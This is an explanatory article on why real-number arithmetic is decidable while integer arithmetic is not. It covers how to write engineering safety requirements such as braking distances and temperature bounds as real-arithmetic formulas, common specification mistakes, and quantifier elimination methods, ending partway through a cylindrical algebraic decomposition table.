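# Machine-checkable specifications of continuous properties for AI and control systems

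## Why statements about real numbers can be decided and statements about whole numbers cannot

Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer's help, that a system meets its specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Many safety requirements concern continuous quantities. *Theory of Reals for Verification and Synthesis of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) lists the temperature of a room, the speed of a car, the glucose in a patient's blood and the amount of chemical in a tank. Engineers model these with real numbers, which correspond to the points on a continuous line. Software now controls many such quantities, but it also counts, loops and stores whole numbers. Whether an algorithm can settle a requirement depends a good deal on which kind of number is involved, and requirements about real numbers are easier to settle.

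The requirements "the tank's pressure stays below 8 bar" and "this program never prints a prime number" both claim that something never happens. Suppose that over four minutes the pressure follows the curve 6 + t − t²/4, with t in minutes. The tank requirement then becomes a sentence about real numbers: for every t, if 0 ≤ t ≤ 4, then 6 + t − t²/4 < 8. A person can check this by hand, because the gap between 8 and the pressure equals (t/2 − 1)² + 1, which is never less than 1. A single algorithm can settle this sentence and every other sentence of its type, but no algorithm can settle the printing requirement for every program.

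### Formulas, theories and decision methods

Platzer's *Real Arithmetic*, a lecture for a computer science course at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the grammar of the language in which the tank requirement is written. Variables and rational numbers combine by addition, subtraction and multiplication into terms. Two terms with =, > or ≥ between them make a formula, and "not", "and", "or" and "implies" build longer formulas from shorter ones. A quantifier, either "for every x" (∀x) or "there exists an x" (∃x), may stand in front of a formula. The formula p < 8 has no quantifier, so its truth depends on the pressure p. In ∀x ∀y (x > y ↔ x − y > 0), quantifiers cover every variable, so the formula is either true or false, and logicians call it a sentence. The expression ∀x ∃y (x > x^y) is not a formula of this language, because the grammar has no variable exponents. The language is first-order,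 meaning that its quantifiers range only over individual numbers, not over sets of numbers, functions or programs.

A sentence is true or false only once we fix which numbers its variables stand for. "There is an x with x · x = 2" is true over the real numbers but false over the whole numbers. Similarly, "there are a and b, both greater than 1, with a · b = n" holds over the whole numbers exactly when n is composite. Over the reals it holds for every n above 1, because √n · √n = n, so it no longer distinguishes composite numbers from primes.

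Rabin (1977), in *Decidable Theories*, describes two ways to specify a theory, which is a collection of sentences. A logician can write down axioms and take everything that follows from them, or can take a structure, such as the real numbers with addition and multiplication, and collect all the sentences true in it. Axioms are complete if, for every sentence of the language, either the sentence or its negation follows from them. Rabin's three axioms for an ordered set, which in effect put the elements in a single line, are not complete. Both the numbers 0, 1, 2, … and the full set of integers, including the negative ones, satisfy these axioms, but only the first set has a smallest element, so neither "there is a smallest element" nor its negation follows from them.

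A class of questions is decidable if one algorithm always halts with the right answer to any question in the class, whereas completeness is a property of axioms. In *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*, Tarski (1998, a reprint of work from 1948) required such a method to be like a recipe, which anyone able to follow directions could carry out without intelligence. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers meets this requirement. Rabin works through 27 and 15, subtracting the smaller from the larger each time: 12 and 15, 12 and 3, 9 and 3, 6 and 3, 3 and 3, 3 and 0. The answer is 3, and the procedure has to stop because the numbers keep shrinking.

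A class of questions is semi-decidable when an algorithm can confirm every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. For example, to learn whether a program ever prints the digit 0, we can run it and wait. The answer is yes if a 0 appears, but if none has appeared after a year, the answer may be no or the program may need more time. If a second algorithm could confirm every no, running the two side by side would always produce an answer, so the class would be decidable.

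Rabin uses this idea to prove that a theory with complete axioms is decidable, provided a machine can recognise the axioms. Given a sentence A, a computer generates every possible proof, one after another, until it finds a proof of A or of "not A". Because the axioms are complete, one of these proofs must exist. This is a legitimate computation because it is guaranteed to stop, even though nobody can tell in advance how long it will take. Rabin remarks that people meeting the argument for the first time often doubt its legitimacy because the running time is unknown.

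### Tarski's theorem

Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order is complete and decidable. Collins, in *Quantifier Elimination for Real Closed Fields by Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition*, dates the discovery to 1930 and the publication to 1948. Tarski's method removes the quantifiers from a formula one at a time, keeping the formula equivalent at each step, until a sentence is reduced to comparisons between fixed numbers. School geometry is also decidable, because coordinates turn statements about points and lengths into statements about real numbers. Rabin's example is the theorem that a triangle with two equal angle bisectors is isosceles, which is notoriously awkward for people to prove.

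### What happens with whole numbers

Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of the whole numbers with addition alone, known as Presburger arithmetic, is complete and decidable. When multiplication is added, the theory is neither complete nor decidable.

Kurt Gödel published the first incompleteness theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the theorem in a form that includes a later improvement by J. Barkley Rosser: any consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of whole-number arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language has statements the system can neither prove nor disprove.

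Fenner (2007), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, derives a version of this from a short program. Let F be a formal system strong enough to prove elementary facts about what programs do. The program takes the text of any program P and searches through all possible texts for a proof in F that P does not halt when run on its own text. It halts if it finds one and otherwise searches forever. If this program halted when run on its own text, it would have found a proof in F that it does not halt on that input. But F can also prove that a finished run has finished, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, the program runs forever on its own text, and F cannot prove that it does, since the search would have found the proof. F also cannot prove that the program halts, as long as F never proves that a program halts when it does not. If the missing statement is added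 as a new axiom, the same theorem applies to the enlarged system.

Gödel had asked about proofs, and Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, asked about methods. He proved a result that applies directly to the printing requirement, that no machine can determine from the description of an arbitrary machine whether it ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. He had already shown that no machine can determine, in general, whether another prints digits forever. Suppose there were a tester for "ever prints 0". Given a machine M, one could make a series of altered copies, the first replacing the first 0 that M prints with another symbol, the second replacing the first two, and so on. A further machine could test these copies in turn and print 0 only if it found one that never prints 0. Applying the tester to this further machine would show whether M prints 0 infinitely often. The same method works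 for the digit 1, and the two results together would determine whether M prints digits forever, which is impossible.

Any program can be rewritten so that it prints 7 wherever the original would print 0, and prints nothing else. The new program prints a prime exactly when the original prints a 0, so a general test for "never prints a prime" would also give a general test for "never prints a 0", which Turing proved impossible. Textbooks now usually present this limit as the halting problem. No algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops.

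Statements about whole numbers remain undecidable even when they are limited to whether an equation has a solution. In 1900 David Hilbert asked, in the tenth of his list of problems, for a method to decide whether an equation built from integers and variables by addition and multiplication has a solution in integers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares x² + y² = 2 with x² + y² = 3. Both equations describe circles and so have infinitely many real solutions, but in integers the first has four solutions and the second has none. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson showed in 1961 that no general method exists if the equations may also contain variable exponents. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that none exists even without such exponents.

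Besides answering Hilbert's question, their proof shows that for every semi-decidable set of whole numbers there is an equation containing n that has an integer solution exactly when n belongs to the set. The numbers that a given program prints form such a set. A question about the behaviour of software can therefore always be turned into a question about adding and multiplying integers, which is at least as hard to answer.

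### Why the larger number system is the easier one

Platzer goes through the familiar number systems and asks of each whether an algorithm can separate its true sentences from its false ones.

| Numbers | Operations | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | addition | yes |
| Whole numbers | addition and multiplication | no, nor semi-decidable |
| Rational numbers (fractions) | addition and multiplication | no, nor semi-decidable |
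| Real numbers | addition and multiplication | yes |
| Complex numbers | addition and multiplication | yes |

Each of these systems contains the one before it, so the real numbers include all the whole numbers. A method for deciding statements about the reals still cannot decide statements about whole numbers, because the language of real arithmetic has no way to express "x is a whole number". If it did, the method would work for whole numbers too.

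No formula in the language of real arithmetic picks out exactly the whole numbers. By Tarski's method, any formula with a single free variable x is equivalent to one without quantifiers, which is a finite combination of polynomial conditions such as x³ − x > 0. A polynomial that is not constantly zero has finitely many roots and cannot change sign between neighbouring ones. In this example the roots are −1, 0 and 1, and the condition holds between −1 and 0 and everywhere above 1. Combining finitely many such conditions with "and", "or" and "not" again gives finitely many pieces. The sets of real numbers that polynomial conditions can describe are precisely the finite unions of points and intervals (Parusiński, 2023). The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so they do not form such a union.

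Although real arithmetic cannot describe the set of all whole numbers, a formula can still single out any finite set of them. For example, the equation n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) = 0 restricts n to 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a formula can describe a gear selector with four positions.

This argument explains why the results of Gödel and Turing do not apply to real arithmetic, but proving that real arithmetic is decidable requires Tarski's algorithm. In *Mechanized Reasoning for Continuous Problem Domains*, Arthan proves that decidability is lost if the language of the real numbers is extended so that some formula N(x) is true of exactly the whole numbers. Any sentence about whole numbers can then be translated into the extended language by replacing "for every x" with "for every x, if N(x)", and "there is an x" with "there is an x with N(x) such that". An algorithm that decided the extended language would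 therefore also decide whole-number arithmetic, which no algorithm can do. Adding the sine function is enough, because it is zero at infinitely many evenly spaced points. A counter without an upper limit can have the same effect in a model of a machine.

Arthan also notes that when a control diagram's components are matrices of fixed rational numbers, and the requirements on its inputs and outputs are written in real arithmetic, every verification problem reduces to a sentence that Tarski's theorem covers and can therefore be decided. No comparable result holds for programs in an ordinary programming language.

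### Undecidable, unprovable, open and expensive

People often run together four different reasons for not having an answer, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

The term "undecidable" applies only to classes of questions. Any single yes-or-no question is answered correctly by either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no", even if nobody knows which. Turing noted that such questions can often be settled for particular classes of machines, although no general process exists. For example, it is easy to prove that a three-line program that prints 4 and stops never prints a prime. The halting problem is therefore not a reason why a supplier cannot verify a specific controller. It does mean that no supplier can provide a tool that settles every such question about every program.

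Whether a statement can be proved depends on the choice of axioms. A standard example is Goodstein's theorem, that certain sequences of whole numbers grow enormously and yet always come down to 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 using axioms stronger than Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it does not follow from Peano arithmetic alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any statement is provable in some system, if only by being an axiom there, and warns against the common reading of Gödel on which some truths cannot be proved at all. Real arithmetic has no true statements that its axioms leave unproved, because those axioms are complete.

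A question is open until someone answers it, which can happen at any time. Hilbert's tenth problem was open for seventy years. In 2007 Fenner listed the generalized Riemann hypothesis among the conjectures that might never be solved.

Other questions can be decided by an algorithm, but it would take too long to run. Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that for Presburger arithmetic every decision algorithm needs, on some sentences, a number of steps that grows doubly exponentially with the sentence's length. Rabin called theories like this undecidable from a practical point of view. In real arithmetic, according to results Platzer cites, the computation needed to remove quantifiers also grows doubly exponentially, with the number of alternations between "for every" and "there exists". When a solver runs for a week on a polynomial requirement without returning an answer, this is the likely reason,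 and a simpler formula or a better algorithm may solve the problem.

### The three parts of a guarantee

A proof of the sentence shows that the tank is safe only if the curve 6 + t − t²/4 describes the tank well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful or safety-critical AI systems should supply quantitative safety guarantees, because testing alone can miss serious failures. It defines such a guarantee by three components.

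The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. For the tank, it would contain the equations linking valve, heater and pressure, and the range of faults and disturbances to allow for. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to include too much rather than too little. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. For the tank, it is p < 8 at all times. For AI systems in general, they want it to express society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation, though they admit that harm and causation are hard to formalise. The verifier supplies an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Under their definition, the certificate may be a proof or a weaker form of assurance, such as an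 upper bound on the probability of a violation.

Tarski's theorem applies to the verifier, and only when both the world model and the specification can be written in real arithmetic. That is a reasonable hope for the tank. For the specification "Never cause a person to be harmed", someone would first have to define both harm and causing harm as conditions on numbers.

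## Writing a safety requirement as a formula over the reals

Engineers usually state safety requirements in ordinary language, for example that a car, once it brakes, must never pass an obstacle in its lane. Someone has to turn each requirement into a formula before a solver can work on it. Most of this work is writing down what the original sentence left out, such as units, ranges and assumptions about the equipment.

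### The braking requirement, step by step

The writer starts by naming each quantity and fixing its unit. Let x be the position of the car's front bumper when braking starts and m the position of the obstacle, both in metres along the lane. The speed at that moment is v metres per second, the brakes reduce it by b metres per second every second, and t is the time in seconds since braking started. The formula doesn't record units, so a solver cannot detect a speed entered in kilometres per hour. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate English and Chinese requirements into formulas, but left unit conversion to ordinary software. The software converts 10,000 feet to 3048 metres, 200 knots to 102.89 metres per second and half an hour to 1800 seconds. Of the 28,880 requirements in their collection, 73% need at least one calculation before anyone can write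 the formula.

The next step is to set the ranges of the variables. The speed v is at least 0, the braking rate b is above 0, and the time t runs from 0 until the car stops. In *Lecture Notes on Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer solves the differential equations for motion with constant acceleration. For a braking car, his solution gives the position x + vt − bt²/2. If the car starts at 0 with a speed of 20 m/s and a braking rate of 5 m/s², this expression rises to 40 metres after 4 seconds and then falls, returning to 0 after 8 seconds, as though the brakes had pushed the car backwards. The expression describes the car only while its current speed, v − bt, is at least 0, so the formula must limit time to bt ≤ v.

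The assumptions state what must be true when braking starts. A car travelling at 20 metres per second cannot stop within 10 metres at this braking rate, so the requirement cannot hold without an assumption about distance. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) derive this assumption by integration in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, a tutorial for a theorem prover. The speed v − bt reaches 0 at t = v/b, and by then the car has travelled v²/(2b) metres. This distance must be at most the gap m − x. Multiplying by 2b gives the condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

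The bound is that the position never exceeds m. The quantifiers come last. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then", the whole requirement is

Suppose a car at position x is moving at speed v toward a stop line at position m, and it brakes with constant deceleration b. If its stopping distance, v²/(2b), is no more than the distance to the line, the car must not pass the line while braking. With t as the time since braking began, this requirement is the following formula over the reals: ∀x ∀v ∀b ∀m ( v ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x) → ∀t ( 0 ≤ t ∧ bt ≤ v → x + vt − bt²/2 ≤ m ) ). The condition bt ≤ v restricts t to times up to the moment the car stops.

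The formula means that for every starting state that satisfies the assumptions, and at every moment until the car stops, the bumper is at or before the obstacle. If the writer drops the distance assumption and the four outer quantifiers, the remaining formula describes the states from which braking stops the car in time, and an algorithm can recover the distance condition by eliminating t.

Many safety requirements are implications, with ranges and assumptions before the arrow and a bound after it. *Real Arithmetic in TLAPM* (Gunasekera, Sogokon and colleagues) gives an example for a weight on a spring with displacement x and velocity y: for all real x and y, if −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.5, then 1 ≤ x² + y² < 4. The paper states this formula in TLA+, a specification language that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use, and the solver Z3 proved it.

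A range can also replace physics that is awkward to model. Quesel and colleagues quote a more realistic equation for braking, which includes the car's mass, the braking torque, two kinds of friction and air drag. It would add five variables, and the computation needed to decide a formula rises steeply with the number of variables. Instead, they let the braking rate take any value between a weakest and a strongest limit, and compute the stopping distance from the weakest. The proof then covers every braking rate in the range, but the car often brakes earlier than it needs to.

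### Common phrases and their translations

The language has no absolute values, maxima, divisions or roots, but each of these has a standard replacement.

| Requirement | Formula | Needed range |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature T stays between 60 and 80 | 60 ≤ T ∧ T ≤ 80 | none |
| Two vehicles are more than p apart | (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² > p² | p ≥ 0 |
| The absolute value of e is at most c | −c ≤ e ∧ e ≤ c | none |
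| The absolute value of e is at least c | e ≤ −c ∨ e ≥ c | none |
| The larger of p and q is at most c | p ≤ c ∧ q ≤ c | none |
| The larger of p and q is at least c | p ≥ c ∨ q ≥ c | none |
| The ratio g/v is at least 2 | g ≥ 2v | v > 0 |
| The square root of y is below 3 | ∃z (z ≥ 0 ∧ z² = y ∧ z < 3) | y ≥ 0 |

The example separation formula in Platzer's *First-Order Real Arithmetic* compares squares because distance is a square root, which the formula cannot contain. Provers built for control systems have the same restriction, so *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) replaces the length of a vector with the sum of its squared components.

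In *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic*, Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues restate "cars don't crash" as the claim that two cars never have the same two coordinates at the same time. This treats the cars as points, so two cars whose centres are a metre apart satisfy the claim even though they have collided. A usable requirement needs the separation formula with a p large enough for the size of the vehicles.

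Removing a division from an inequality requires attention to the sign of the denominator. For example, if g is the gap to the car in front in metres and v is the speed in metres per second, a following distance of at least two seconds means g/v ≥ 2. Multiplying both sides by v gives g ≥ 2v when v is positive and g ≤ 2v when v is negative. If the sign of v is unknown, the formula has to cover both cases: (v > 0 ∧ g ≥ 2v) ∨ (v < 0 ∧ g ≤ 2v).

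Square roots need similar care. The new variable z stands for the nonnegative real number whose square is y. No such number exists for y = −1, so *Semantics and Axiomatization for Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic* (2021) gives the claim "the square root of −1 is less than 1" a third truth value, neither true nor false. Real arithmetic has only two truth values, and which one results for y = −1 depends on how the requirement is written. The formula in the table is false, while the equally natural ∀z (z ≥ 0 ∧ z² = y → z < 3) is true. The two formulas agree whenever y ≥ 0, so stating that range removes the problem.

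The same two forms apply to every range on a quantified variable. "For every t from 0 to 4" joins the range to the rest of the formula with an arrow, and "there is a t from 0 to 4" joins it with "and". *Deciding Predicate Logical Theories of Real-Valued Functions* (Ratschan, 2026) abbreviates them as ∀t ∈ [0, 4] and ∃t ∈ [0, 4]. The two are easy to mix up, and the resulting formula no longer expresses the requirement. For example, ∃t (0 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 4 → p > 8) is true whatever the pressure p is, because t = 5 makes the part before the arrow false and an implication with a false condition counts as true.

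### Safe actions and the order of quantifiers

Some requirements concern what a controller is able to do. Suppose a room must stay between 19 and 21 degrees. Over the next hour the weather changes its temperature by d, somewhere between −2 and 2 degrees, and the heating and cooling can change it by any u between −3 and 3. The requirement that a safe action exists for every disturbance is

∀T ∈ [19, 21] ∀d ∈ [−2, 2] ∃u ∈ [−3, 3] ( 19 ≤ T + d + u ∧ T + d + u ≤ 21 ).

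This formula is true because u = 20 − T − d always lies in the permitted range and brings the room to exactly 20 degrees. Since u comes after d, its value may depend on d, so the formula describes a controller that has the value of d before it acts. If the controller must choose u without that value, the order becomes ∀T ∃u ∀d, and the formula is false. For any fixed T and u, the disturbance can change the final temperature by up to 4 degrees, and the permitted band is only 2 degrees wide.

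The order of the quantifiers should follow the order in which the variables' values become known. A system designer who writes ∀d ∃u for a controller without a disturbance sensor will get a correct proof about a controller that has one, because the formula lets the control input u depend on the disturbance d.

### Timed requirements

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, called signals. Its two most common operators are F, for "eventually", and G, for "always", each with a time interval. The requirement "the temperature T falls below 80 within 5 seconds" is written F[0,5](T < 80).

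*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) defines both operators with quantifiers over time. At the start, F[0,5](T < 80) holds if T(t) < 80 for some t from 0 to 5, and G[0,5](T < 80) holds if T(t) < 80 for every such t. Ye and colleagues derive both from a third operator, "until". In their definition, φ U[a,b] ψ holds if ψ is true at some moment in the interval and φ is true at every moment before that moment.

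If T(t) is a polynomial, replacing the operators with quantifiers gives a formula of real arithmetic. STL does not guarantee this, because its basic conditions may contain any function of the signals, including sine.

Operators can be nested. F[0,5] G[0,20](T < 80) requires the temperature to be below 80 at some moment in the first 5 seconds and stay there for the next 20. Dokhanchi and colleagues used a car requirement that whenever the speed v exceeds 80 in the first 40 seconds, the engine speed r stays above 4000 for the next 30 seconds: G[0,40](v > 80 → G[0,30](r > 4000)).

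The phrase "falls below 80" is ambiguous. A liquid that starts at 75 degrees and stays there satisfies F[0,5](T < 80), even though its temperature never falls. If the writer means a crossing, the formula has to require a temperature of at least 80 followed by one below 80. Ye and colleagues found phrases like "drops below" common enough to need a rule, and they treat such a phrase as a crossing only if the requirement explicitly describes the change.

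### Unrolling a fixed number of steps

Digital controllers measure and act at separate moments, so the signal is often a list of numbers instead of a curve. Suppose a hot liquid stands in a room at 20 degrees and loses a tenth of the difference every second, so that each temperature is 0.9 times the previous one plus 2. It starts between 90 and 100 degrees. To check the five-second requirement, the writer gives every second its own variable, T₀ to T₅, and copies the rule once for each step:

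∀T₀ … ∀T₅ ( 90 ≤ T₀ ∧ T₀ ≤ 100 ∧ T₁ = 0.9T₀ + 2 ∧ … ∧ T₅ = 0.9T₄ + 2 → T₀ < 80 ∨ T₁ < 80 ∨ … ∨ T₅ < 80 ).

"Eventually" has become a chain of "or", and "always" would become a chain of "and". The sentence is true because even from 100 degrees, the temperature falls to 92, 84.8 and then 78.32, so it is below 80 after 3 seconds.

Phases of continuous motion unroll in the same way. In one of the models by Quesel and colleagues, the car's controller reads its sensors at most ε seconds apart, and in the worst case the car accelerates at a rate A for all ε seconds before it brakes. The first phase moves the car forward vε + Aε²/2 metres and raises its speed to v + Aε. The second phase is the braking problem again, starting from the new position and speed. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at 5 m/s², it covers 10.25 metres before braking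 and 44.1 metres while braking. It therefore needs 54.35 metres to stop, compared with 40 if it had braked at once.

Bounded model checking searches for violations within a fixed number of steps. Quesel and colleagues list Flow* and iSAT-ODE among the tools that do this for hybrid systems. The result holds only up to the chosen limit, and the formula gets longer with every step. For a controller that acts every 50 milliseconds, a formula covering one hour must include 72,000 steps.

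### What the language cannot express directly

No formula of real arithmetic can express "x is a whole number", and tools treat integers and reals as strictly separate types. The software by Gunasekera and colleagues rejects x − 0 = 1.0 for a real x because it classifies 0 as an integer, so the user has to write 0.0.

Unrolling a control loop for a fixed number of steps gives a formula, but no single unrolling covers every number of steps. A loop that may repeat indefinitely therefore needs an invariant, a condition that each pass through the loop preserves.

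Adding sine to the language would make it undecidable, yet Ratschan points out that sine is a solution of a very simple pair of differential equations, x′ = −y and y′ = x. Models of rotating parts and swinging loads therefore involve sine even when nobody writes "sin". A fixed heading is easier to handle, because variables c and s with c² + s² = 1 can replace the cosine and sine of the angle. The language also lacks the exponential function. In *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X*, Gallicchio, Tan and colleagues let users of a prover define such functions by the differential equations they satisfy, but this takes the requirement outside real arithmetic.

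**Words with no measured quantity.** Like "harm", "reckless" and "too close for comfort" need a measurable substitute, such as a contact force or a distance, and someone has to defend the choice. Even "no collisions" can be the wrong substitute for safe driving, because another vehicle can hit a stationary car. Quesel and colleagues note that when other drivers may be malicious, defining safety means deciding who is to blame for an accident. They consider having to settle such questions one of the main benefits of formal verification.

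### Faulty specifications and their symptoms

Reading a formula carefully is a poor way to find mistakes in it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid and asked whether every plan that met the specification would win. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, meaning every such plan would win, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan meeting it would lose. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were especially likely to accept specifications that allowed a loss, and they were nearly as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. The task was harder than checking a single inequality, but real requirements are often harder to check than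 the specifications in the study.

Faults do leave symptoms in a solver's answers, though, and a writer who knows them can look for them.

A safety requirement can be true only because no state satisfies its assumptions. Suppose one engineer adds v ≥ 30 to the assumptions of the braking sentence and another adds v ≤ 25. No car meets both conditions, so the sentence is true whatever follows the arrow. The symptom is a proof that succeeds too easily and still succeeds when the bound is replaced by its opposite. The solver can test for this directly by checking whether any values satisfy the assumptions. Quesel and colleagues warn that the same thing happens when a model contains an impossible test such as a² < 0, because the proof then covers no behaviour.

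The error in their cruise-control example is harder to spot. The controller had to keep the speed from exceeding a set value. The proof succeeded, but it also succeeded after they swapped in a controller that always accelerates. The equations of motion applied only up to the set speed, so the model made speeding impossible whatever the controller did. After they extended the equations to higher speeds, the original controller passed and the faulty one failed. Testing with a controller that is known to be bad takes little effort, and any buyer of a verified system can request it.

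If the writer leaves out b > 0, the braking sentence becomes false. A solver can return the counterexample b = 0, v = 0, x = 1 and m = 0, which describes a car without brakes parked beyond the obstacle. A counterexample that could not occur in reality is the symptom of a missing range. Fulton's tutorial *KeYmaera X* (2017), on KeYmaera's successor, attributes most failed early proof attempts to missing obvious assumptions, such as upper and lower bounds, and recommends using counterexamples to find them. When Quesel and colleagues deliberately omitted the stopping-distance condition, KeYmaera returned a counterexample in which a car with a speed of 986 passed the stop sign within a tenth of a time unit. The unfinished proof also contained a formula equivalent to the missing condition.

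In these cases the missing range causes a false alarm, which someone will investigate. A missing range for a variable after "there exists" can instead cause a false proof. For example, without the limits on u, the room requirement is true for any disturbance, because the formula then describes a heater with unlimited power.

If the braking sentence ends in the strict bound "< m" instead of "≤ m", it fails for a car that stops exactly at the obstacle, for example with a speed of 20, a braking rate of 5 and a gap of 40 metres. This error shows up as a counterexample in which two quantities are exactly equal. If touching the obstacle is acceptable, the bound should be "≤ m"; otherwise, the distance assumption has to be strict as well.

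A specification can also use "≤" where it needs "<". In one model by Quesel and colleagues, the car may accelerate only if its position plus its stopping distance is strictly less than the position of the stop sign. With "≤", a car standing exactly at the sign could drive off. Where a model switches between two sets of equations, however, both regions must include the boundary. If one set applies for speeds below the limit and the other for speeds at or above it, the model cannot pass from one to the other, and a car that starts below the limit can never reach it.

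Software can look for some of these faults before anyone models the system. Dokhanchi and colleagues checked 87 specifications that people had written with a graphical tool for ten car requirements. Five were true of every system or of none, nine contained a redundant condition, and five contained a part that had no effect. A redundant condition can be a sign that someone misread the requirement. One requirement was that at every moment in the first 40 seconds, the speed would go over 100 within the next 10 seconds. A participant also required the speed to stay above 100 for the whole 40 seconds, a much stronger condition that made the original one redundant. Most checks in their examples took seconds or minutes, but one specification took 11 hours.

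Training does not prevent such errors. In a separate survey, a person with a background in formal logic had to express the requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. They wrote F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100)), which every drive satisfies. If the car is ever at 100 or below in the first 30 seconds, the condition is false at that moment, so the implication is true. If the car is above 100 the whole time, the second part is true at the start. The formula again uses an arrow after "there exists" where it needs "and".

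The remaining 68 specifications passed all the checks, so they had none of these logical defects, but they could still express the wrong requirement. Some faults appear only during testing. Any test drive in which the car never exceeds 80 satisfies the engine-speed requirement above, so Dokhanchi and colleagues also report the test runs in which the condition before the arrow never came true.

Language models can now draft the formulas, and their drafts need the same checks. Ye and colleagues had people judge translations of 100 English requirements, accepting any formula with the right meaning. Their small model and Claude Opus 4.7 each got 53% right, and DeepSeek-V4 got 50%. The general-purpose models often chose wrong operators, mishandled conversions or attached a condition to the wrong signal. People without training in logic have difficulty judging such output. To help them, *Automatic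 Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses models to explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula represents, and it discusses software that draws formulas as timelines. Such aids need to be tested in experiments, since Siu and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy over the raw formulas when they presented their specifications as indented English text or as decision trees.

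## Deciding a polynomial formula and what it costs

Tarski's method decides a sentence by removing its quantifiers, a process called quantifier elimination. For a formula with free variables, the same process gives a condition on those variables. Engineers often want this condition more than a yes-or-no answer, because it gives the exact speeds and distances at which a requirement holds.

### Linear formulas

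In a linear formula, only fixed rational numbers multiply the variables. Platzer begins with ∃x (x > 2 ∧ x < 17/3). Some x lies between the two bounds exactly when the lower bound is smaller than the upper one, so the formula is equivalent to 2 < 17/3, which is true.

With several bounds, every lower bound must be less than or equal to every upper bound. In the room requirement, the starting temperature T, the weather's change d and the controller's change u must add up to between 19 and 21 degrees, with u between −3 and 3. The lower bounds on u are −3 and 19 − T − d, and the upper bounds are 3 and 21 − T − d. This gives four inequalities. Two of them, −3 ≤ 3 and 19 − T − d ≤ 21 − T − d, are always true. The other two simplify to 16 ≤ T + d ≤ 24, which does not contain u.

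A program removes "for every" by looking for a counterexample. The room requirement fails only if some T from 19 to 21 and some d from −2 to 2 have a sum below 16 or above 24. A sum below 16 means d < 16 − T. Since d is at least −2, this requires T < 18, which contradicts T ≥ 19. The same steps rule out a sum above 24, so the requirement is true. The intermediate conditions also show that the controller could cope with weather changes of up to 3 degrees.

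This method is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Its weakness is that the number of inequalities can grow quickly, because it pairs every lower bound with every upper bound. With 10 of each, the first round produces 100 inequalities. If those split evenly into lower and upper bounds on the next variable, the second round produces 2,500, and another even split gives more than 1.5 million in the third. Many of them are redundant, and practical tools spend effort discarding them.

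Platzer's lecture solves the same example differently, by testing a few values of x: the two bounds, their midpoint, and values beyond every bound in either direction. If none of these works, no x does. Virtual substitution, which Volker Weispfenning developed from 1988, extends the idea to quadratic polynomials by substituting expressions for their roots.

### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

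A polynomial of higher degree may have many roots, and their number can depend on the other variables. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which Collins introduced in 1975, handles any degree. It divides the space of all possible values into finitely many connected regions called cells. Within one cell, each polynomial in the formula is always positive, always zero or always negative. The formula therefore has the same truth value throughout the cell, and testing a single point is enough to determine it.

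The method has three stages. The requirement "x² + bx + 1 is positive for every x" is simple enough to illustrate all of them in full. The aim is to find the values of b for which it holds.

The first stage, projection, removes x by computing polynomials in b alone. Their roots mark the values of b at which the arrangement of the roots in x can change. Two roots of one polynomial can merge where its discriminant is zero, roots of two different polynomials can meet only where their resultant is zero, and a root can go to infinity where the leading coefficient is zero. This example has one polynomial, whose leading coefficient is always 1, so only the discriminant matters. At a merged root the derivative 2x + b is also zero, so x = −b/2. Putting this value into x² + bx + 1 gives 1 − b²/4, which is zero exactly when the discriminant, b² − 4, is zero.

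The second stage divides the b-line at −2 and 2, the roots of b² − 4. This gives five cells: the two points and the three open intervals they separate. The program picks a sample value of b from each cell.

The third stage, lifting, substitutes each sample value into the original polynomial. This leaves a polynomial in x alone, whose roots a computer can locate.

| Cell | Sample b | Polynomial in x | Roots | Positive for every x? |
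|---|---|---|---|---|
| b < −2 | −3 | x² − 3x + 1 | about 0.38 and 2.62 | no, it is −1 at x = 1 |
| b = −2 | −2 | x² − 2x + 1 | 1 | no, it is 0 at x = 1 |
| −2 < b < 2 | 0 | x² + 1 | none | yes |
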